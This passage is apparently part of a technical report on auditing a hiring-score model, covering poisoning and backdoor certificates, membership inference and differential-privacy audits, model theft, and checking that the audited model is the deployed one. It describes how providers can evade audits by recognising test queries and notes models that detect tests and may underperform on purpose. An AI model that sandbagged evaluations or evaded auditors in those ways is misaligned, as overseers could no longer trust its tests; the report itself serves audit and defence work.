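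An applicant's published score is the median of their 101 scores, which is the 51st when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Without the ten poisoned records, the median would have been between the 41st and 61st of these scores. If the 41st and 61st are both within 5 points of the published score, the poisoned records cannot have moved it by more than 5 points, whatever they contained.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy, since each network learns from only about 500 applications. To tolerate 250 poisoned records, the company would need at least 501 groups of about 100 applications each. The certificate also covers only the scoring networks. They all take their input from the downloaded language model, so a backdoor there could mislead all 101 at once. Protecting the language model the same way would require training hundreds of language models on separate parts of the data, which would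 be far too expensive.

The third kind of evidence is a cryptographic proof that the weights came from running an agreed algorithm on agreed data, which is possible in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that such a proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoors change only those numbers. The auditor could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

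Auditors can check training with less computation by repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to them by publishing their fingerprints. The auditor then reruns randomly chosen stretches and compares the results. This catches widespread cheating more easily than a single change. If the trainer tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50, the chance of rerunning the altered stretch is 5%. The auditor also has to allow for small rounding differences between machines, so an attacker can make changes small enough to fall within that allowance.

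Neither check is possible for the downloaded model unless its publishers kept and released the necessary records. Some developers do release them. The developers of Pythia, an open family of language models, published its code and intermediate weights, which allowed Souly and colleagues to resume its training from halfway through. Switching to such a model would give the hiring company records to audit. But even a perfect proof of training would not show that the data was clean, since an honest run on a dataset with 250 poisoned documents can still install the backdoor.

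If the company keeps its current model, the auditor can report that a scan found nothing, name the scanner, the model version and the kinds of trigger it looked for, and mark the claim as unconfirmed. The company can also reduce the damage a backdoor could do by scoring each application a second time with a language model from an unrelated publisher and having a recruiter read any CV whose two scores differ widely. A trigger planted in one model would probably not work in the other, unless both were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

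## Leakage of training data and theft of models through queries

Attackers can try to learn about a model's training data and weights by querying it, because its answers contain some information about both. One claim about the ranking tool is that nobody can work out from its scores whether a particular person's application was in the training data, or rebuild the model by sending it queries. An auditor has to check the two parts of this claim separately, because a developer can offer a mathematical guarantee about the training data that the auditor can test, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an attempt to copy a model has succeeded.

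### Attacks through queries and stolen files

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. The answer can be sensitive. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part can reveal that someone has the disease. With the ranking tool, an employer who has an employee's CV might find out that the employee has applied for a job elsewhere.

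In reconstruction, also called training data extraction, the attacker recovers the content of a record, such as an applicant's phone number. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from model inversion, which recovers general features of a class of records rather than any individual record.

In model extraction, an attacker tries to steal the model itself. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes exact extraction, which recovers the weights, from functional imitation, in which the attacker trains a cheaper model on the original model's answers.

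None of these attacks involves breaking in, unlike the Paradox.ai breach, in which researchers gained access with only a password. Penetration testing and code review address such breaches, including the theft of stored weights. But a company with perfect access control can still leak information through scores that its recruiters are entitled to see. Nor does a privacy guarantee for the model protect a database with a weak password.

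### Measuring membership inference

Models usually make smaller errors on their training records than on new ones. The simplest attack therefore computes the model's loss on a record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. This is often wrong because some records have a low loss under any model, even one that wasn't trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues correct for this in their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which works as follows:

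1. Train many reference models (often 256) on random subsets of similar data, so that some have the record in their training data and others do not.
2. Compute each reference model's loss on the record. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with it and another to the rest.
3. Compute the real model's loss ℓ on the record, and divide the height of the first curve at ℓ by the height of the second:

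Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

4. Guess "member" if Λ is above a threshold.

To measure how much a model leaks, the auditor runs the attack on known members and known non-members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

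Average accuracy is a misleading measure of these attacks. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right about any given person 50.05% of the time. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but among 100,000 applicants, the first exposes 100 people and the second is practically useless.

Real attacks show the same problem. Carlini and colleagues found that the simple loss attack was 60% accurate on an image classifier, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. It was good at recognising non-members, which rarely harms anyone. AUC, which researchers also use for backdoor detectors, has a similar fault because it averages over false positive rates too high for any attacker to accept.

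The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the people tested are members. For an attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, 98% of positive guesses are right if half of the people tested are members, but only about a third are right if 1 in 100 is a member.

Jebreel and Sánchez tested LiRA on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting. At most 10% of the tested records were in the training data, and the attacker could set thresholds only from reference models. Under these conditions, LiRA's positive guesses often became much less reliable. The set of records it flagged at the lowest false positive rates also changed considerably between training runs, so an auditor should not use one run to list the people at risk.

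### The dispute over test sets for language models

Several papers reported AUC values of about 0.8 for membership inference on large language models. But the researchers built their test sets after the models' release, often without knowing exactly what the developers had trained on. For example, the WikiMIA test set uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack can do well on it by telling old articles from new ones.

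*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested this with classifiers that never query the language model. A classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on that test set. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined six test sets built after the fact and found strong differences between members and non-members in all of them.

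*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using intermediate weights of the Pythia models, whose developers had shuffled the training data. It treats data used before a chosen training step as members and data scheduled for later as non-members. Because of the shuffling, both sets come from the same mixture, and word-counting classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Wang and colleagues also ran six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5, which is chance level.

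This might mean that the models leak very little, or that the attacks are weak. None of the six attacks trains reference models, which takes a lot of compute for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. LiRA, which uses reference models, clearly beat chance, so the earlier results were partly due to weak attacks. But its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models went through their training data once, as is common for large models. Repetition increased the leakage. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

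Fine-tuned models, which matter more to the hiring company, seem to leak more. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 and, on one dataset, a true positive rate of 19.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack needs a reference model, but the public model behind the ranking tool could serve as one. Recruiters see only a score, which gives an attacker less information than a language model's word probabilities. The auditor would have to test how much less.

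Even a strong attack may not establish whether a developer used a particular document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that an accuser cannot know the attack's false positive rate without sampling comparable documents that the developer could have used but did not, and that nobody can sample them properly after training. An auditor who starts before training can solve this problem by tossing a coin to decide whether each test record goes into the training data.

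### Measuring reconstruction

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use invented records called canaries. The researchers mix some into the fine-tuning data and keep others out as a control. After training, they give the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and compare its next 10 tokens with the true ending. They subtract the successes on the control canaries to correct for endings that are easy to guess.

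Real models can reproduce much longer passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers obtained near-verbatim book text from commercial models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced it without a jailbreak. The paper treats the amount extracted as a loose lower bound on what the models had memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. Memorisation varied widely, but Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books. Famous books probably occur many times in training data, so these results are a poor guide to the risk for a CV that occurs once.

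According to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning models on one author's work made them reproduce memorised passages from unrelated authors' books. An auditor therefore can't conclude from refusals alone that a model doesn't contain a text, especially if customers can fine-tune the model.

Membership inference is also no substitute for a reconstruction test. Among the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, Hayes and colleagues found 713 real members. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of these.

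### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a rare case of a security property that has an exact definition and that auditors can check from both sides. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ

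If ε is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. δ is a small extra change allowed in that probability, such as 1 in 100,000.

Developers usually achieve this with a training method called DP-SGD. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every record in a random batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit c to length c, sums the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to c before updating the weights. No record can therefore move the sum by more than c, and the noise hides changes of that size. A program called a privacy accountant then calculates ε for the whole training run.

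The resulting proof gives an upper bound on ε that holds against every attack, including future ones. The bound covers the tool's scores as well as its weights, because no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee.

Attacks provide the lower bound. Let S be all the trained models for which an attacker would guess "member", and let D contain the record in question while D′ does not. The probability on the left of the definition is then the attack's TPR, and the one on the right is its FPR. Rearranging gives

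ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

For example, if an attack has a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% and δ is near zero, ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A developer who claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong, unless the measured rates are off by chance.

To allow for sampling error, the auditor replaces the measured rates with confidence limits. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack correctly identifies the record in 500 of the first group and falsely identifies it in 10 of the second. At 95% confidence, the lower bound falls from 3.9 to about 3.2. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, it falls to about 2.0.

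An exact guarantee can still be weak. The table gives the highest TPR any attack can achieve at an FPR of 1% when δ is zero.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The auditor also has to check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single applications with an ε of 1, someone who applied five times is guaranteed only an ε of about 5. If the company uses DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, the proof does not cover the people whose data was used to train the downloaded language model.

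### When the code does not match the proof

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a published training method that came with a proof and open-source code. The method's developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21. At that ε, an attack's true positive rate can be at most about 1.23 times its false positive rate, ignoring δ.

The auditors added one mislabelled digit to the training data. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, then guessed that a model had been trained on the digit whenever its loss on the digit was below 2.64. These guesses were right for 4,922 models and wrong for 174, a ratio of 28. After allowing for sampling error, the auditors concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

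The cause was a mistake in the code. The program divided each record's gradient by the batch size before limiting the gradient's size, then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. With 4,096 records in a batch, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues point out that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

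With access to the code, auditors can find such mistakes with less effort. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program on a dataset and store the output of every step that adds noise. They then add or remove one record and run the program again, but make the noisy steps return their stored outputs. Everything else should now be identical, and any difference means that private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. Their tool also compares the inputs to each noisy step between the two runs. If one record changes the input by 2 and the code assumes a change of at most 1, the noise is too small. They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

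### Audits with a single training run

A company can train a small digit classifier thousands of times, but not a large language model. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) therefore test many records at once. The auditor prepares a set of canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After one training run, the auditor ranks the canaries by score, guesses "included" for the highest and "left out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.

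If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for an ε of 1. Too many correct guesses therefore refute the claimed ε. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, ε is at least about 1.6 at 95% confidence. Even 100 right out of 100 would show only that it is at least 3.5. As *UniAud* (2025) notes, the number of observations limits the largest ε that an audit can detect.

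In an experiment with an image classifier and white-box access, Steinke and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.8, while the proof guaranteed at most 4. The gap may come from a cautious proof or a weak audit. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that the older method, which uses many runs, can get arbitrarily close to the true ε if the auditor picks the right datasets, but one-run audits of some algorithms seem unable to.

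Later work has narrowed the gap:

- *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a stronger attack and raises the lower bound by up to three times in some cases.
- *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designs canaries that are easier to detect, though the benefit is less consistent when ε is 1.
- Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, work with the canaries' scores directly, since turning them into yes-or-no guesses discards information.

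However, some published lower bounds are too high. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds and report the one that gives the largest ε, which exploits chance much like repeating a test until it passes. Steinke and colleagues chose their number of guesses in a similar way. In a re-analysis of earlier audits, the uncorrected bounds exceeded the proven maximum up to four times as often as their stated confidence level allowed, and correction reduced the bounds by 5% to 93%. One remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data, as Tramèr and colleagues did, since an auditor who skips this step may accuse a company whose code is correct.

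If the company has already trained its model and cannot repeat the run, the auditor can only compare known members with known non-members, which brings back the problem of mismatched test sets. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) and *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) propose corrections for the differences between the two groups. Inserting canaries during training makes these corrections unnecessary.

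### Models without a formal guarantee

If the hiring company trained its model without differential privacy, there is no proven upper limit on ε. The auditor can still attack the model, but the result is only a lower bound on the leakage, because a better attack could reveal more. LiRA, for example, was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates, so a model that passed an audit in 2020 might have failed one in 2022.

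The result also depends on the canaries, because a real applicant with a very unusual career may be easier to identify than any invented one. Mitchell and colleagues address this by having a language model write canaries with more randomness than usual, which makes them odd but still readable. They also repeat some canaries to test how well the model protects a secret that several records share.

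They also found that training data can leak even when a company releases only artificial records written by its model. To measure this, they fine-tuned a second model on the artificial records and tested whether it treated the original canaries differently from the control canaries. This detected more leakage than searching for copied phrases. A company that plans to share artificial CVs should therefore have them audited as well.

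### Resistance to copying

Some models are easy to copy exactly. Suppose the tool's score were a weighted sum of 300 numbers plus an offset, and an attacker could compute those numbers for any CV. Each unrounded score would give one equation in the same 301 unknowns, so 301 suitable CVs would reveal all the weights and the offset. Researchers have extracted linear models, decision trees and small networks with a moderate number of queries, and later recovered part of the weights of production language models, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

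The auditor can check exact extraction by comparing the recovered weights with the real ones. Imitation is harder to judge because there is more than one measure of a good copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* distinguishes accuracy extraction, where the copy matches the original on natural inputs, from fidelity extraction, where it also matches on adversarial inputs. Accuracy extraction is enough for someone who wants to sell a rival hiring tool, but an applicant who wants to use the copy to develop hidden text needs fidelity extraction.

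*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) finds that research on model stealing has no shared threat model or best practices for evaluation. Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, proposes metrics for language models, but a metric does not determine how close a copy must be to count as stolen.

Differential privacy doesn't help against model theft, because it limits the influence of single training records, while an imitator wants the behaviour the model learned from all of them together. Customers pay for that same behaviour, so a company can't hide it and still sell the tool. At best, a guarantee could limit how good a copy anyone can make with a given number of queries, but that limit would depend on what the attacker already has, such as the public language model the tool is built on.

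In practice, companies rely on query limits and monitoring. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that each query in a model extraction attack may look plausible, so a defender has to look for patterns across many queries. Spreading the queries over several accounts makes those patterns harder to see.

An auditor can still report the result of a specific attempt. In an invented example, a tester starts from the public language model, sends the ranking tool 20,000 CVs and trains a copy on the scores. The copy's score is within 5 points of the tool's for 91% of new CVs. A second model, which the tester trained on public data without querying the tool, comes that close for 78%. The queries therefore improved the match by 13 percentage points, and the company has to decide whether that is enough to threaten its business.

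## Whether the audited system is the one in use

Suppose an auditor has shown that version 2.3 of the ranking tool stays within its limits for invisible text and rescanned CVs. An applicant rejected last week can rely on this result only if version 2.3 scored the application. Audit reports often conflate the claim that the tested model has a property with the claim that the company now uses that model. Attack tests, statistical bounds and formal proofs address only the first claim, since they don't show which weights the server loaded.

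### How the system in use comes to differ

The simplest reason the audited system may differ from the one in use is that it has been updated. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of whether it polarises users.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and an auditor who compares only the weights will miss this. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a system prompt to tell three models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models mostly answered accordingly.

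A provider may also serve several models from one address. Cai and colleagues describe providers that send some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Providers may do this to save money or to cope with heavy demand.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers by comparing the answers with the typical answers of known models, and 11 failed this check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy doesn't show what caused it, and that a match with another model's answers is evidence of substitution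 but not proof.

Some companies treat auditors differently from everyone else. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads than they would have with other search terms.

### What each level of access allows

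Casper and colleagues add two intermediate levels to black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Grey-box access reveals some of a model's internal numbers. De facto white-box access lets auditors run any computation on the weights through an interface, but they cannot copy the weights.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets and any attack that needs only queries | Test the model separately from its input and output filters |
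| Grey-box | Also guide attacks with, for example, the probability of each word | Use gradients or fine-tune the model, in most cases |
| De facto white-box | Also use gradients, study internal computations and fine-tune | Copy the weights |
| White-box | All of the above, and copy the weights | Find out how the developer trained and deployed the model |
| Outside-the-box | Examine code, training data, internal test results and deployment details | Query or attack the model, unless combined with another level |

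More access to a model helps auditors test its properties, but it doesn't help them much in confirming that the model is the one in use. A company can give auditors one set of weights and run another on its servers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box audits have an advantage here, because their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This guarantee holds only if the provider can't tell the auditor from a customer.

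An auditor of the ranking tool could score 200 CVs on a copy of version 2.3 provided by the company, then upload the same CVs to the live tool through an ordinary employer's account opened under another name. If the live tool is also version 2.3, the scores should agree apart from rounding.

### How a provider can pass an audit it should fail

The 2024 paper *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* describes the problem formally. A provider shows the auditor a fair model and later switches to one that is more accurate but possibly unfair. The new model gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked, so repeating those questions doesn't reveal the switch. A company could do this by storing the scores of the audited CVs and returning them when those CVs are submitted again.

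Often a provider needs to falsify very few answers. Godinot and colleagues work this out for fairness audits, which compare how often two groups get a positive decision. If the gap between the groups is larger than the audit permits, then

number of answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

With 200 people in each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a percentage point, so the provider has to change two of the 400 answers to hide an excess gap of one percentage point.

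Robustness audits have the same weakness. If the ranking tool fails on 1% of rescanned CVs, a test on 2,995 of them will produce about 30 failures. A company that recognises the rescans can return the score of the original CV in those 30 cases, and the auditor will report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

One defence is to include some questions whose true answers the auditor already knows from elsewhere, for example from using the public service anonymously. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of the auditor's k check questions goes unrecognised with probability q, the chance of catching the provider is

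1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

For two changed answers in 400, even 50 check questions that the provider never recognises give only a 22% chance.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) have the auditor compare all the answers with a labelled dataset and suspect manipulation if too many disagree. They prove that a provider who knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can always evade this check by submitting one that is also fair, if one exists. This applies to an auditor who relies on a public benchmark, because the provider has access to it too.

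Keeping the dataset private helps, but providers could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then tried audits with up to 5,000 questions. The gap that a provider could hide shrank towards zero on the smile-recognition task. Some of it always remained on the other tasks, because models from honest providers also make more mistakes on harder tasks and the auditor has to allow for that.

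Godinot and colleagues instead hide which questions count:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the provider from learning which entries the auditor read.

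The provider now has to falsify answers across the whole set. The retrieval takes milliseconds for small sets. In a simulated audit of predictions about criminal defendants, the provider had to change 156 answers instead of 39 to hide half of the gap between racial groups. With 50 check questions, the chance of catching the provider rose from 68% to 90%. But in an audit of hate speech detection, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the data and the gap was tiny, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The method also can't stop a provider from answering the entire candidate set with a different model, which only the check questions could reveal.

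Some recent models also say during a test that they think they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use access to models' internal workings to investigate whether models deliberately underperform in tests.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Auditors who can query a live service anonymously can try to work out which model produced the answers. Cai and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. Programs trained to recognise a model's style could not tell full models from quantised copies, and were right about 50% of the time. A statistical comparison of two sets of answers did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a quantised copy. Looking for identical texts also failed, because the answers of commercial services never exactly matched those of the same model on the researchers'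 own computers, even with the random choice of words switched off.

Comparing the probabilities of individual words worked better, but many providers don't reveal them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can also spot specially constructed questions and send them to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only ordinary questions and the text of the answers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising each answer is to it:

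z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how randomly the model picks words, which shift all the answers together. The method first corrects for this shift, then counts the answers with z above 3. If another model wrote some of the answers, the count will usually be too high.

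An audit with 200 questions cost less than $0.16 in fees. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 services that appeared to be honest. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the provider's usual settings, however, it never detected when 10% of the answers came from the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform, even with 400 questions. This was its worst result, and it matters most for auditors concerned about updates.

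The auditor also needs the weights of the claimed model. Outsiders can therefore check services that offer open models, but they can check services that offer a closed model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only if its developer cooperates.

### Why providers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights, because a thief who copies them gets the product of an expensive training run and can remove the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues accept this concern and add that sharing even partial information can be risky, since some of a model's internal values may allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention privacy law, export controls and the danger that an auditor who works for several companies will carry information between them.

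Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a leading AI developer costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that continuous oversight costs several million dollars a year.

These arguments are stronger against letting auditors copy the weights than against letting them run tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality agreements like those for financial auditors. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. They think these precautions could reduce the risk of leaks to about the same level as the risk from the developer's own staff.

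However, an auditor who works on the company's computers must trust that the interface connects to the right model. Protecting the weights makes it harder to check which weights are in use, and several technical methods are meant to make both possible.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The method that needs the fewest resources is a hash, or digital fingerprint, which publishers also use to sign model files. The auditor hashes the weights, the code and the configuration, including any system prompt, and signs the hashes together with the test results. This works for models of any size, and publishing a hash doesn't reveal the weights.

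A fingerprint identifies a file, and a signature proves that the auditor vouched for it, but neither shows which file the company's servers run. The company could keep the audited file on a disk while its servers run another.

### Attestation from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed area whose memory is encrypted and which even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement about the program in the enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this as follows:

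1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement with the image's fingerprint and the key.
2. The provider and the auditor check this statement. The provider then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Neither can read what the other has sent.
3. The enclave runs the test. The chip signs the result along with the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the signed statement goes into a public log.
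4. When the model later serves users, an enclave loads it and checks its fingerprint against the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics processor. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of this difference comes from the lack of a graphics processor, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same kind of processor without an enclave.

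Fitting the model into the enclave required quantising it. An enclave can sign a statement that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the quantised model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, although other settings differed too. An auditor who tests the quantised model while users get the full one is not testing the model in use.

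Newer graphics processors also have enclaves. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on Nvidia's H100 and found that using the enclave lowered output by 15.4% with one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to normal commercial use. The largest models need many graphics processors, but Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend across several processors.

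Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware manufacturer. In the Nitro prototype, Amazon both makes the secure hardware and runs the data centre. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves, for example by observing a chip's memory use or tampering with its memory. Repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers makes a false result less likely, but breaking any one of the enclaves is then enough to leak the model's weights.

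Someone also has to confirm, through an ordinary code review, that the public software image does what it should. Users have to check the signatures, or a provider could send their requests to an unprotected server. The ranking tool is small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the company could run the parser, both models and the sorting step in an enclave. The recruiter's browser could then reject any ranked list without a valid signature.

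### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. For a model, the secret is the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a version that works layer by layer:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on a user's request and publishes a fingerprint of each layer's output.
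3. For each layer, it computes a proof that the committed weights turn the layer's input into its output.
4. The user's software checks the proofs, and checks that the commitment belongs to the announced model.

Cryptographic proofs of inference require no special hardware, and the provider cannot cheat unless the underlying cryptography or the proof software has a flaw. But producing them takes the provider a lot of computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B and found that it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens.

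That estimate may be too pessimistic because it assumes a separate proof for every token, while a model can process a finished text in one pass. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving steps of training, took 131 seconds for a 512-token text with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still describes proving as the bottleneck and discusses specialised chips as a way to speed it up.

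An auditor can request proofs for a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose the provider commits to all its answers for a day, and the auditor then demands proofs for 50 chosen at random. If another model produced a tenth of the answers, there is a 99.5% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. At 388 seconds each, the 50 proofs would take about 5.4 hours.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and reveals those along a randomly chosen path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4. However, the auditor has to assume that a different model would produce noticeably different values, and each check reveals some of the weights.

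A company can use similar proofs to show its score on an entire evaluation without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* stresses that the proof must always tie together the model, the input and the computation. A proof about the scoring network does not show that the parser passed on the right text, and if the commitment is to the wrong weights, the proofs will still be valid but will be about the wrong model.

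### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. The dates in the table are their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | What it requires | What it can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of black-box access to several versions, some internal documents and a few interviews | Any intentional concealment, or gaps between documents and practice | Already |
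| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in systems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
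| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification with attested hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them, including which model it deploys. They can report, for example, that they found no dangerous ability within three weeks, but they can say little about the company as a whole. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check that the models they examine are the ones in use. They do this partly with statistical signatures of a model's answers, but *API-TAIL* failed to detect a previous release, which suggests that such signatures need support from deployment records.

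AAL-3 would satisfy most readers of an audit report, but not those who believe the company would take any opportunity to cheat. AAL-4 is meant for those readers, such as a government checking another country's compliance with a treaty.

By January 2026, auditors had reached only AAL-1, in a few early pilots. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. The published measurements fit this assessment, since the enclave experiments described above used models with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

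### When a change calls for a new audit

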